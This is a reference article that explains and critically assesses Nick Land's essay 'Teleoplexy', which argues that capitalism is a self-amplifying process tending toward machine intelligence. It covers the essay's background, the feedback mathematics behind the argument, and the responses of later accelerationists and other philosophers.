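# Nick Land's "Teleoplexy": capitalism as a self-amplifying machine intelligence

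## What is "Teleoplexy", and where did it come from?

"Teleoplexy: Notes on Acceleration" is a short essay by the English philosopher Nick Land about capitalism and machine intelligence. Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian first published it in 2014 in their anthology *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader*. Land argues that technology and commerce form a single self-reinforcing process that tends toward an artificial intelligence arising from the market itself. He coined the word "teleoplexy" for the peculiar kind of purpose he finds in capital.

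The essay has 21 numbered sections, §00 to §20, each a single dense paragraph. Land mostly defines and asserts, without data or equations. He borrows his vocabulary from control engineering, Austrian economics and the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft, and ends with the aphorism "Fate has a name (but no face)." But he also says that accelerationism, the school of thought he speaks for in the essay, must eventually measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying" (§08). In §14 he describes, but does not carry out, a research programme whose findings could go for or against him. The essay can fairly be read as a hypothesis with some notes on what testing it would involve.

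### Feedback, purpose and the intelligence explosion

A process has feedback when its output affects its input. Negative feedback opposes change. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near a set temperature by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The governor on a steam engine regulates speed in the same way. As the engine runs faster, two spinning weights swing outward and close the steam valve. Land calls this kind of correction "compensatory".

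In positive feedback, a system's output increases its input. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it round again, louder each time, until the system howls. Savings at compound interest grow the same way, because each year's interest earns further interest.

The word "acceleration" can describe different kinds of growth. Let x be the size of a quantity and k a positive constant. The simplest negative feedback is dx/dt = −k(x − s), where s is the set point, and any gap between x and s dies away. The simplest positive feedback is dx/dt = kx, which gives exponential growth. Every doubling takes the same time, about ten years at 7 per cent a year. If the percentage growth rate instead rises in proportion to x, so that dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call such a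 point a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then, but it does predict a break, whereas exponential growth can continue for centuries without one. Land writes in §01 that acceleration is the normal behaviour of any circuit stimulated by its own output. That is true of both positive-feedback equations, and he does not say which of them fits capitalism.

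Positive feedback also tends to run out, as when a fire burns all its fuel. Land grants in §02 that explosions last only in "the most radically anomalous cases". He therefore expects modern societies to spend much of their practical effort on keeping an explosion under control, and he sees government and regulation as that effort.

Teleology is explanation by ends or purposes. A knife has a blade because somebody wanted to cut things, and Aristotle explained an acorn's growth by the oak it was to become. Modern biology doesn't explain growth by such aims, but biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood. They call this teleonomy, the appearance of purpose produced by a blind mechanism, in this case natural selection. Animals with better hearts left more offspring, and after enough generations the heart looks designed. Similarly, if wasteful firms go bankrupt, the survivors can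 look as though someone had planned the whole industry for thrift.

The distinction matters to Land because he says in §08 that the purposiveness of capital is indistinguishable from teleonomy. The objection that the economy has no mind, and therefore no goals, does not address his argument. He put the point more plainly three years later in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, where he wrote that a self-amplifying circuit has no meaning outside itself: "It grows in order to grow." A teleological reading of that sentence credits the economy with an intention, but as teleonomy it means only that whatever makes capital grow tends to spread, and whatever slows it tends to disappear.

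The British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. If people built a machine better than any person at every intellectual task, it would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This is a positive feedback loop in which intelligence grows. Growth runs away, following the steeper of the two equations above, if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. It slows down if improvements become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Good imagined people building such a machine on purpose. In §14, Land instead imagines the loop running through the economy, where prices steer capital into automation and machine self-improvement, so that the market does the selecting.

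### Land's route to the essay

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, and much of his work there drew on French theory. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that dissolves customs and fixed social roles, then restores some of them. They called the dissolving "deterritorialization". In a much-quoted passage, they asked whether the revolutionary path might be to go further in the direction of the market, to "accelerate the process". In *Malign Velocities*, the critic Benjamin Noys (2014) reads the French books of that decade as a contest in which each writer accused the others of clinging to some point of escape from capital, such as desire or death. These writers still aimed to break capitalism. Land gave up looking for a way for people to escape it and sided with the process.

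At Warwick, Land and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, a group of staff and students who mixed philosophy with cybernetics, cyberpunk novels and dance music. Mackay and Avanessian describe its writers as siding with the Terminator, the film robot that travels back in time to wipe out human resistance to the machines.

That plot is close to the thesis of Land's "Machinic Desire" (1993), where he wrote that what people take for the history of capitalism is an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence, which has to assemble itself out of its enemy's resources. This is absurd as a claim about physics, and Land offered no physics. A more sober reading is that investors spend money today based on what they expect to exist tomorrow, so the prospect of a machine can already draw labour and materials into building it. Land spells out a version of this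 in §12 of "Teleoplexy", where values that do not yet exist gain power over present economic life.

"Meltdown", which Land presented in 1994 and which Noys dates to 1997, tells the same story in the form of a history. In it, trade, navigation and calculation combine in Renaissance Europe and set off the runaway growth of machines and markets. Markets begin to manufacture intelligence, political attempts to control the process fail, and nothing human survives. "Meltdown" already contains most of the thesis of "Teleoplexy" (2014). The later text adds an attempt to state that thesis as economic theory, with a named mechanism in the price system and an admission that the prediction might be wrong.

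In the earlier versions, the CCRU writers had looked forward to technology taking human identity apart. Mackay and Avanessian observe that the 2000s instead brought Myspace and Facebook and a "banal resocialisation", in which people used the new networks to display conventional selves. This counts against the prophecy about culture, but much less against the claim about capital, since the same companies were investing their revenue heavily in computing.

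After leaving Warwick, and after a breakdown in the early 2000s, Land moved to Shanghai. In the 2010s he became a leading writer of the neoreactionary movement, also called the Dark Enlightenment after his series of essays of that name. The movement is openly anti-democratic. Land rejects equality as a political ideal, thinks elected governments sacrifice the long term to please voters, and favours states run like companies under a chief executive. In these years he also wrote about eugenics and racial theories of intelligence.

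The thesis about capitalism and AI is some twenty years older than this politics and can be true or false independently of it. But the essay connects the two. If growth is the primary process and every attempt to steer it is a brake, then democracy is a brake too. In §04, Land lists "social justice" among his examples of compensation, alongside central banking and the balance of power. Someone could accept his description of the circuit and still conclude that the brakes need strengthening, because feedback theory gives no reason to prefer runaway growth to regulation.

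### The remarks of March 2014

A few weeks before the anthology's editors signed their introduction, Land spoke briefly to the Incredible Machines conference. The transcript, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, is the clearest short statement of what he thought he was doing. Land (2014) said that the question named in the title had guided all his interests for two decades. "Teleological identity" means that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same thing in terms of where they are heading, even if a stock exchange and a computer program look nothing alike today.

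His example was the early AI safety movement. He described people who began by trying to build artificial intelligence, came to assume that it would arrive anyway, and then asked what "structures of security" might protect humanity from it. He said this change of mind tracks an equivalent one in political economy. He did not spell it out, but the rest of the talk makes it fairly clear that he meant the long dispute over whether to control markets or leave them alone. On this view, researchers who want to contain an AI are doing the same job as officials who want to regulate an industry.

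Land pointed to the vocabulary that free-market economics shares with the study of complex systems as evidence. Free-market economists speak of spontaneous order and of "catallaxy", Friedrich Hayek's term for the order that emerges from many separate exchanges. Complexity researchers use similar terms, such as self-organization and autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction. Land recalled Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, which drew such analogies across many fields in the 1990s under the influence of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. He also cited experiments in which simple robot parts, bolted together without a central plan, produced coordinated behaviour. Critics at the time called the mixture of this science with deregulation and small government the "Californian Ideology", and Land accepted that the science and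 the politics went together.

All this shows that the same people have often liked both ideas, but not that markets and thinking machines are one process. Systems can share a form of organization and still develop quite differently. An ant colony, for example, is also self-organizing but shows no sign of an intelligence explosion. Land seems to have known that he lacked proof. He ended by asking the audience whether the two sides "really are usefully separated" and what point they might be converging on. He tries to answer these questions in "Teleoplexy".

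### Noys's label and the anthology

Noys, an opponent of Land's ideas, gave "accelerationism" its name. He first read Land and the CCRU in the early 1990s, while writing a thesis on the French writer Georges Bataille. He compared their ideas with the New Right's talk of dissolving the state and called the result "Deleuzian Thatcherism". When such ideas revived in the 2000s, he wanted a more exact term of criticism and settled on "accelerationism". He later realised that the word appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science fiction novel *Lord of Light*, which he had read but forgotten as a source.

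Accounts date the term's coinage to either 2008 or 2010, depending mostly on whether they count blogs or only print. *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a history by Xenogothic, a blogger close to the scene, places its first use in online debates of the late 2000s. The University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, a report on the influence of Noys's research, gives 2010, the year of his book *The Persistence of the Negative*, but notes that blog debates had already informed his definition. Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?* (2015) also traces the name to that book, so 2010 is the safest date for the term in print.

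The label "accelerationist" has never fitted Land very well. Noys aimed it chiefly at French thinkers of the 1970s who wanted to push market forces until capitalism broke. In 2025, in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys still defined the movement by its hope of reaching a postcapitalist future, while treating Land as the embodiment of its "right and reactionary" wing. Land doesn't expect a postcapitalist future. In "Teleoplexy", capital is the process that accelerates, and it produces more capital, in the form of a machine intelligence.

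Land fit awkwardly in the anthology for the same reason. Mackay and Avanessian compiled it after Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" in 2013, a left-wing text that adopted Noys's pejorative term for its own political programme. The anthology collects three groups of older writings, from Marx's 1858 notes on machinery to the CCRU, followed by contemporary responses to the manifesto. The editors acknowledged that they were constructing a genealogy and that others were possible. Xenogothic rejects one part of it, arguing that accelerationism began as a response to the political deadlock after the 2008 financial crash and was only secondarily a continuation of 1990s thought.

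"Teleoplexy" comes second from last in the volume, after several essays on how reason, design or collective planning might take charge of technology. According to the editors' summary, Land replies that "acceleration" can refer only to the positive feedback in market prices. On this view, asking "what do we want?" is another attempt to slow that process down.

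## How does the essay argue that capitalism is becoming a machine intelligence?

Land opens "Teleoplexy" (2014) by saying that "acceleration" describes how capital accumulates over time (§00). He takes his account of capital from Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, a nineteenth-century economist of the Austrian school, who explained it as "roundabout" production.

### Roundabout production

Roundabout production means making a tool first and then using it to make the thing you want. The economics textbook *No Free Lunch* gives the example of Robinson Crusoe, who can catch one fish a day or spend perhaps two weeks making a net. Böhm-Bawerk's own example, in Econlib's *The Nature of Capital*, is a peasant who lives some way from a spring. He can walk there and drink from his hand whenever he is thirsty. He can spend a day hollowing a log into a pail, for which he needs an axe and a tree. Or he can fell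 several trees, hollow out the trunks and lay them end to end, so that the water runs to his door. The longer detour gives him more water for less daily labour. Böhm-Bawerk calls the intermediate products, such as the axe, the pail and the channel, "capital".

The net shows why Land treats technology and economics as one process, which he calls "techonomic". To get the net, which is a technology, Crusoe has to go without for two weeks, which is saving in the economic sense. Land adds that technology and economics are nearly the same only once the growth of capital has "ignited". Even with that limit he overstates the case, because somebody can buy a second identical net, which is investment but not invention, or invent a better knot with almost no saving. The overlap is still large in an industrial economy, and that is enough for most of Land's later claims.

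A bigger gap in the argument is that a fishing net doesn't help Crusoe make more nets. Roundabout production becomes positive feedback only if he uses the time he gains to build a boat, and then better tools for building boats. Böhm-Bawerk starts his chapter by saying that all production aims to satisfy human wants, so for him roundabout production ends in consumption, such as a drink of water. Land keeps the idea of roundabout production but drops this aim, and he doesn't defend that choice until §07.

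### Explosions and traps

According to §01, there are only two kinds of feedback process, "explosions and traps", and modernity is an explosion. Land uses "trap" to mean a process that negative feedback holds in place. Many real processes are first one and then the other. For example, a new product spreads faster as more people talk about it, then slows down when most people own one.

Land gives no numbers, so the following example is this reference's own. Three quantities start at 1, each with a basic growth rate of 0.05 a year. One grows toward a ceiling of 10, one grows exponentially, and one grows faster than exponentially.

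| Year | With a ceiling: dx/dt = 0.05x(1 − x/10) | Exponential: dx/dt = 0.05x | Faster than exponential: dx/dt = 0.05x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 19 | 2.23 | 2.59 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 2.72 | infinite |

At year 5, a 4 per cent measurement error would be enough to confuse neighbouring curves. A year before the explosion, the explosive quantity is only at 20. The percentage growth rate is a better guide. It stays at 5 per cent on the exponential curve and falls slowly from 4.5 per cent on the curve with a ceiling. On the explosive curve, it rises from 5 per cent to 10 per cent at year 10 and 100 per cent at year 19. To support his thesis, Land therefore needs evidence that the growth rate itself climbs as capital accumulates, but he offers none. A long record of economic growth fits all three equations.

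### Why the brakes get the first word

In §03 to §06, Land tries to explain why the runaway process attracts so little theory. He argues that a process that drives itself needs no advocates, while people who want to restrain it have to make a case, so they write the laws and the textbooks. Land calls this the "primacy of the secondary" and writes, "It is the prison, and not the prisoner, who speaks."

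Land thinks people in many fields have the same habit of starting from a settled state and describing change as a disturbance of it. Ecologists took the mature, stable ecosystem as their reference point, and biologists gave selection priority over mutation. Composers and mystery writers resolve the discord they have set up. The question "Which kind of future do we want?" (§05) reflects the same habit, because anyone who asks it assumes that existing people, with their existing wants, should choose.

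This is partly true of institutions. Central banks publish and explain their inflation targets, while the firms whose borrowing drives a boom publish no theory of booms. But economists have studied self-reinforcing growth directly, as have writers on the intelligence explosion since Good. The argument also doesn't show that the explosion is real. People who like stability would object to Land's thesis whether or not it was true, so their motives aren't evidence about it, and he still has to answer their objections.

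### Means that become ends

The oldest objection to modernity, which Land calls the Perennial Critique, is that it turns the world upside down by making the tool the master. Land says in §06 that this complaint belongs to neither left nor right, and in §07 he accepts it as a description of modernity. Means of production tend to become the ends of production, and machines come to exist for the sake of more machines. Land calls the result a "robot rebellion", or a "shoggothic insurgency", after Lovecraft's fictional shoggoths, creatures bred as slaves that rose against their makers.

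The essay barely explains what drives this reversal. Vincent Lê supplies a mechanism in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, and Land tells him he agrees with most of it. Lê argues that competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better production instead of their own consumption. Suppose two bakers each want a bigger house. If one buys a better oven and cuts her prices, the other must buy one too or lose his customers. Both keep spending their profits on better ovens instead of bigger houses, even though neither cares about ovens.

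This explains well why reinvestment can escape the wishes of the people who do it, but it falls short of a full reversal. As long as the bakers' income comes from people who eat bread, the loop depends on human wants, and an oven whose bread nobody bought would go out of production. For the machine to become "its own end", as Land puts it, the demand would have to come from other machines or from firms trading with one another.

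In §08 he coins "teleoplexy" for this twisted purposiveness and packs several meanings into the word:

- an inverted purpose, in which the means has become the end;
- a second-order purpose, which changes what other purposes are for;
- a purpose that refers to itself, and so becomes complicated;
- an emergent purpose, the same as teleonomy in biology;
- a simulated purpose, which only looks like one.

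These meanings need different evidence. The example of the bakers illustrates inversion and emergence, but any process of selection produces emergence. The example doesn't support the idea of a system that represents its own purposes and revises them. Land moves freely between the meanings, so a reader who accepts the weak ones can end up accepting the strong ones without noticing.

Land also says that teleoplexy is an intensive magnitude, like speed or temperature. Adding a litre of water at 20 degrees to another litre at 20 degrees doubles the volume but leaves the temperature the same. Similarly, a large economy need not be more teleoplexic than a small one, so total output would be the wrong measure. In §09, he lists what he expects to rise with teleoplexy, including complexity, connectivity, efficiency and energy use. Together these form a scale of "absolute but obscure improvement",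 which markets select for through productivity, competitiveness and asset values.

### Is growth a goal?

Land borrows his terms from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, but one of its founding papers is awkward for his argument. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, however orderly it is, because it doesn't move toward a final condition. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting the path of enemy aircraft.

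Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which a system registers how far it is from its goal and corrects itself. Positive feedback only adds to the signal. They note that if a target-seeking machine overshoots and its corrections start to amplify the error, it swings more and more widely and misses. By this standard, a process that "grows in order to grow" has no goal, because no state of the world would count as reaching it.

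Land has a partial answer, since emergent and simulated purpose, two of the meanings he gives "teleoplexy", require only the appearance of a goal. His claim in §07 that the machine becomes its own end requires more than that. To defend it, he could point out that firms correct their errors. A company that misses its profit target cuts costs or changes its products, and investors move money out of industries that disappoint them. So capitalism contains many goal-seeking parts, and their corrections may on balance push toward growth. Growth would then be a regular result of people's goals, but the whole economy would still lack a goal of its own that it would keep pursuing even if people and firms began to want something else.

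### Is it intelligence?

In §08, Land presents capital as a mind by writing that teleoplexy "is indistinguishable from intelligence." He gives no argument before making this claim. In §09, he lists intelligence among the things that teleoplexy correlates with. This only makes sense if the two are different things, and in that case he has yet to show how closely they correlate.

The economics of prices, which Land mentions in §14, best supports his identification of capitalism with machine intelligence. When a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. The market has solved an allocation problem that no single participant understood. If intelligence means solving problems by processing information, markets have some of it, and so does natural selection when bacteria evolve resistance to a drug. But an intelligence explosion also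 requires the system to improve itself, and nothing in the tin example makes the market better at handling the next flood. Land stipulates the identity, and he relies on its strongest version when he reaches the Singularity. Reza Negarestani makes a related complaint in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), where he argues that nobody can defend an "obscure" improvement as an improvement.

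### Three obstacles to measurement

From §10 onward, Land asks how anyone could detect teleoplexy and proposes looking at prices. He sees three difficulties with using prices this way, and he is more careful here than elsewhere in the essay.

Land calls one difficulty commercial relativism (§11). Money rations claims on resources, and a price records what people will exchange for a thing, not what the thing can do. If every price and wage doubled overnight, no machine would become more capable. If the cost of a calculation falls by half each year, a firm with a flat computing budget doubles its computing power every year, but its accounts show no change. Using physical time instead of money doesn't help much because, as Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) points out about Böhm-Bawerk's theory, it is hard to say when a period of production begins or ends. Crusoe's net might take two weeks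 to make, or two weeks plus the time somebody spent making his knife.

Historical virtuality (§12) is the problem that asset prices include guesses about the future. A share in a robotics company may be expensive because its robots work or because investors hope they will. A rising price may therefore be evidence of a coming machine intelligence or of a bubble, and the two can look alike for years.

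Systemic reflexivity (§13) arises because the market is already trying to value itself. If an analyst published a reliable index of teleoplexy, traders would buy whatever scored well, which would move the prices behind the index, and the index would need correcting. Land concludes that teleoplexy measures itself, and that this is the ultimate purpose of computerized financial markets.

### The Techonomic Singularity

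In §14, Land predicts an intelligence explosion in the form of an economic loop. As prices steer capital into automation, some of the automated systems become able to copy and improve themselves. They also take over pricing, so they direct the next round of investment better than people did, toward whatever speeds up their own development. At the limit, the price system becomes a self-improving intelligence. Land expects this to happen under a monetary system largely free of politics and based on distributed digital currency, though he admits that the system's form is not yet clear.

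Land's argument is doubtful at the step from profit to self-improvement. Businesses profit from what buyers will pay for, and the inventor of a general improvement often collects only a small part of its value. A factory that could copy itself cheaply would soon bring down the price of its own products. Investors may still invest heavily in self-improving machines if they expect to receive enough of the gain. Whether they do depends on patents, competition and the cost of research, none of which Land discusses as conditions for the loop.

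### Camouflage and aborted singularities

If capitalism were becoming a machine intelligence, official figures might not show it, for several reasons Land gives in §16 to §18. Governments manage their currencies and have an interest in how the economy looks. The law requires capital to have an owner, so a trading program that earned money and reinvested it by its own rules would appear in the records as somebody's property. Statisticians count computers, phones and 3D printers in people's homes as consumer goods, although their owners can produce things with them.

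In §19 Land discusses large organizations, such as companies, digital networks, research institutions, cities, states and intelligence agencies. These respond to more than market signals, so they can hide the process and change its course. Land thinks an intelligence explosion running through the US National Security Agency would have very distinctive features. He concedes that the Singularity might be "aborted", perhaps for the sake of a "friendly AI", meaning one designed to serve human interests, or a "singleton", a single power able to settle the world's direction. He also allows that left accelerationists might capture a state to disrupt the process.

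This passage is at odds with Land's reputation for treating the outcome as inevitable. In his conversation with Lê, Lê calls politics a friendly AI project, because communism, fascism and social democracy all try to abolish capitalism or subordinate it. Lê thinks politics can change only the speed of the process. Land is less sure. He describes capitalism as an anomaly that escapes when societies fail to contain it, and he thinks it began in northern Italy because rival city-states couldn't coordinate. An engineer whose invention was unwelcome in one city could sell it to the next. Imperial China, in his view, was very good at containment. He says that for some years he and other neoreactionaries feared that politics was destroying capitalism, and that the arrival of large language models makes this despair look overstated.

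If Land is right about the Italian cities, containment depends on coordination, and a sufficiently united world could manage it. But he also tells Lê that, seen from the other side, capitalism "has already taken the future". He compares this tension to the one in Calvinism between God's plan and human choice, and leaves it unresolved.

### Can the thesis be wrong?

The research programme in §14 could contradict Land's argument. He says a full negative result would amount to an adequate ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity dominates the planet. In the growth example, a researcher who showed that capital follows the curve with a ceiling would also have to explain what sets it.

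By §20 Land's position seems to have changed. He now says that only the hyperintelligence itself could grasp what it is, because the problem is exactly as complex as the hyperintelligence. He has a point about complete understanding, since anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would be just as strong. But a weak player can predict that the stronger one will win, and can check the prediction by counting games. Testing Land's thesis only requires a forecast like this, so the argument in §20 doesn't justify leaving one out.

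The argument's main weakness is that Land names no date, quantity or threshold. If growth disappoints, he can attribute it to the camouflage described in §16 to §19. He made the argument even harder to refute in 2017, when he wrote that anything able to feed acceleration consistently must be capital by its very essence. A planned economy that outgrew every market economy would seem to refute him, but under this definition he could call it capital.

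*Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, an extract from a book on Land, proposes that his thesis is both true by definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried", and something that only experience can establish. Kant thought that no statement could be both. On this reading, the thesis is a "hyperstition", the CCRU's word for a fiction that makes itself real, and the arrival of superintelligence would show that artificial intelligence had been part of the concept of capitalism from the start. This captures Land's tone well, but it postpones the evidence indefinitely, because a Singularity that hasn't happened could always happen later. A testable version would be, for instance, that the percentage growth rate of productivity will rise as capital accumulates, with a stated period after which a flat or falling rate would count against the thesis.

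### A formal model of capital as an agent

*Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) tries to state the idea in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The paper defines Capital as a historical "agential system" that arises within society and consists of quantified value and whatever seeks to maximize that value.

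In this model, an agent receives observations and chooses actions. The agent is a rule that uses the history so far to give a probability for each possible action, and the environment is a rule that gives a probability for each next observation. Ten propositions add detail to the model. Capital comes in discrete units, like cents. Each unit makes certain observations and actions available to whoever controls it, and some actions generate new units. Agents, such as people, companies or nations, control groups of units, and a larger group gives its agent more power to act. The available actions and observations change over time, and some states can become permanently unreachable.

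In Proposition 10, the agent's goal is to increase its own holdings. Formally, it maximizes the sum of γᵗr, where r is the capital gained at time t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 ten steps ahead counts for about 35 today if γ is 0.9, but only about 0.1 if γ is 0.5, in which case the agent considers almost only near-term gains.

Carissimo and Korecki argue that capital is artificially intelligent only to the extent that optimization determines what its agents do. People decide partly by ethical values and other considerations that nobody can quantify, while a recommendation algorithm or a trading program only optimizes. To the extent that optimization determines its agents' behavior, capital can process more value than any of its members could and pursue accumulation as a goal. They add that optimization doesn't justify attributing intent to it.

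The condition improves on Land's "indistinguishable" because it is a matter of degree and suggests measuring how much of the world's capital moves by automated optimization. The model is less convincing as support for his conclusion, because Proposition 10 assumes the goal that Land needed to establish and assigns it to the separate agents. Two companies that each maximize their own capital can ruin each other in a price war, so the fact that every agent has a goal doesn't show that the whole system has one. Carissimo and Korecki also note that maximization is ill-defined in an open system, where new actions keep appearing and old ones vanish. This problem resembles the missing final condition of Rosenblueth and colleagues.

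The model also lacks an intelligence explosion. Accumulation lets an agent observe and do more, but the model has no proposition under which the agent gets better at designing its successor, and none that sets how fast new units appear. It is compatible with all three growth curves. Carissimo and Korecki leave its validation to later work on economic crises, large transfers of wealth and the distribution of capital.

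## What did later accelerationists and e/acc take from Land?

Land doesn't expect capitalism's runaway process to serve human purposes at all. Most of the people who took up his ideas kept the idea of this process but thought it could serve people. Left accelerationists wanted to use its technology to build a postcapitalist society. The effective accelerationists of the 2020s, or e/acc, promised that it would make everybody richer.

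### Speed or acceleration?

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) on the website Critical Legal Thinking, a year before Land's essay. They start with climate breakdown and the financial crisis, and argue that the left answers both with marches and small local projects. They treat Land, like Marx, as a model accelerationist thinker, but complain that he "confuses speed with acceleration". Capitalism moves fast, they write, but only within fixed limits. Firms must make a surplus from their workers' labour, a pool of unemployed people keeps wages down, and money goes wherever it earns most. For them, acceleration is also "navigational", a search for directions that those limits rule out.

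Land and his critics are partly arguing about the word "acceleration". In §00, Land uses it to mean growth that feeds on itself. His critics' use is roughly parallel to the one in physics, where a car that rounds a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour is accelerating because its direction changes.

They also disagree about whether capitalism in fact holds technology back. Williams and Srnicek point to patent wars and to John Maynard Keynes's unmet 1930 forecast that capitalism would cut the working day to three hours. They also write that the only thing still developing is "marginally better consumer gadgetry". That claim is much less plausible now, since the AI build-out accounted for almost 40 per cent of US economic growth as of 2025, according to *The New Yorker*'s *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The point about working hours has held up better, but it does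 little to refute Land, who never said that growth would give people free time.

The manifesto proposes keeping the machinery of capitalism, including its logistics, finance and digital platforms, and redirecting it "towards common ends". That requires planning, and its main example is Project Cybersyn in Chile. In the early 1970s, Salvador Allende's socialist government connected state-run factories by telex to a control room in Santiago so planners could spot shortages early. Williams and Srnicek concede that Cybersyn failed, but blame the political and technical constraints of the time. The case therefore leaves open whether such planning would work with modern computers.

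For the medium term, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek want a network of left-wing think tanks, media reform, and a new alliance of workers in insecure jobs. Each is meant to strengthen the others in "a positive feedback loop". They keep Land's idea of a self-amplifying process but apply it to a political movement instead of capital.

### Stopping and steering

Land classes this kind of planning as compensation. He concedes in §19 that the left might capture a state and disrupt the process, even to the point of stopping capitalism. His opponents' programme depends on being able to steer capitalism, which he does not concede.

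Land explains the difference in his conversation with Lê. Ordinary property, he says, exists by permission of a political authority, which can withdraw it. The Soviet Communist Party withdrew it, then allowed markets again under Lenin's New Economic Policy because the alternative was starvation. Deng Xiaoping later reintroduced markets in China on a larger scale. On this account, a government can shut markets down and accept poverty, or let them run, but it can't choose the economy's goals and still have the growth that markets produce.

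Two episodes of central planning are too little evidence for so broad a rule. When governments banned leaded petrol, they changed the direction of engine design, and carmakers kept improving engines. Land could answer that this was a small correction and that the manifesto asks for far more. But if small corrections work, the rule needs a limit, and neither side explains how large a correction can become before growth stops.

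In 2017, Land denied that destroying capitalism could be separated from intensifying it, and said left accelerationism was not a serious prospect. He is friendlier to communists who want markets to run freely. One of them, a writer on X called Jehu, expects capitalism to make human labour obsolete and so give everyone free time. Land has theoretical quibbles with this, but he tells Lê that his response to communists who advise acceleration is "then I'm your brother". He judges allies by whether they would speed up the process, regardless of where they think it leads.

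Around 2017, a group of bloggers including Vincent Garton and Edmund Berger drew a more radical conclusion, which they called unconditional accelerationism. They objected to both left and right accelerationism because each attaches a political programme to a process that nobody controls. Garton called the resulting attitude "antipraxis". It meant that people should give up the idea of mastering the whole process by collective action, though not that they should do nothing.

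Vincent Lê defends a closely related view on philosophical grounds. He defines capitalism very broadly, as the improvement of means for its own sake together with competition to find out which improvements work. He argues that because anyone who pursues a goal needs means, every goal-directed being practises capitalism to some degree, including a revolutionary who wants to abolish it. On this view, politics can speed capitalism up or slow it down but can't change its direction.

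Lê's definition supports this conclusion only because it is so broad. A monastery that improves its irrigation would count as slightly capitalist, so even if no society can escape capitalism in this sense, one might still be able to do without stock markets. Politics can also slow the train, and if it can do so without limit, it can keep the train from ever arriving, which for most practical purposes is as good as leaving the track. Land makes a similar point when he says that libertarians had a compelling theory of how capitalism should work and still lost, because societies kept spending the proceeds on other things.

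### Lê's reading of Land

Lê's book *Unknown Lands: Decoding Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy* is dated 2025, but *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026) reports that he wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018. In a June 2026 Aeon essay, *The no-human future*, Lê argues that Land's one aim throughout his career has been to attack our habit of treating ourselves as the centre of reality. Around 1988, Land thought an uprising against capitalism would do this best. By 1993, he had decided that capitalism itself would do it better, because it was on the way to producing an intelligence that would show how limited ours is.

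Lê's reading explains how Land could move from the far left to the far right without changing his main idea. It fits "Teleoplexy" less well, because Lê calls the original accelerationism a philosophy of human extinction, while the essay is mostly about capital, prices and measurement.

Lê also objects to how the word "accelerationism" is now used. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 gave a section of his manifesto to "accelerationism", by which he meant destabilising society until it broke down. In 2024 the head of Australia's security agency, ASIO, used the term for white supremacists who want the present order to fall. These extremists share little with Land's theory of capital. Land describes a system that grows by its own success, while they want to destroy the existing system and restore an imagined past. But the audiences have overlapped more than the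 theories. *The New Yorker* mentions meme accounts inspired by Land and his fellow neoreactionary Curtis Yarvin that spread "fashwave" videos, and Land's own writing on race made such borrowing easier.

### Objections from philosophers

Reza Negarestani, whose essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" is in the same anthology as "Teleoplexy", returned to the quarrel with Land in Triple Ampersand in December 2025. He is one of the few recent critics who cite "Teleoplexy" itself. He accuses Land of protecting his position from reasoned objections by treating any objection to the runaway process as friction or a nervous defence of the status quo, so that Land never has to answer it.

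Negarestani thinks the mistake comes from treating market selection as proof that an outcome is right. He sums up the objection by calling price "a signal, not a reason". An outcome can win in a market without being right, and its success doesn't show which of its features people chose it for. Millions of people own a phone with a compass app, for example, but very few chose the phone for the compass. Prices are similarly ambiguous. A low wage may reflect how little buyers value the work or how few choices the worker has.

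Negarestani also rejects Land's argument that if everything we want requires Pythia, Land's name for a self-improving machine intelligence, then Pythia is what we really want. He replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he wants oxygen rather than writing. The reply is sound, but it doesn't address the weaker claim that competition can force people to keep investing in machines regardless of what they want.

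Lê had already defended Land in a 2019 article, "Spirit in the Crypt". He argued that human debate tests ideas only against human standards and that a superior intelligence would expose our illusions better, so "only time will tell". Negarestani answers that Lê is himself giving a reason while claiming that reasons are obsolete. Lê is right that experiments often settle what arguments can't, but they need a standard for judging the result. A flight test settles whether an aircraft works because engineers agreed beforehand what counts as flying. Land says the improvement that markets select for is "obscure", so we would have no standard for judging the outcome, however long we waited.

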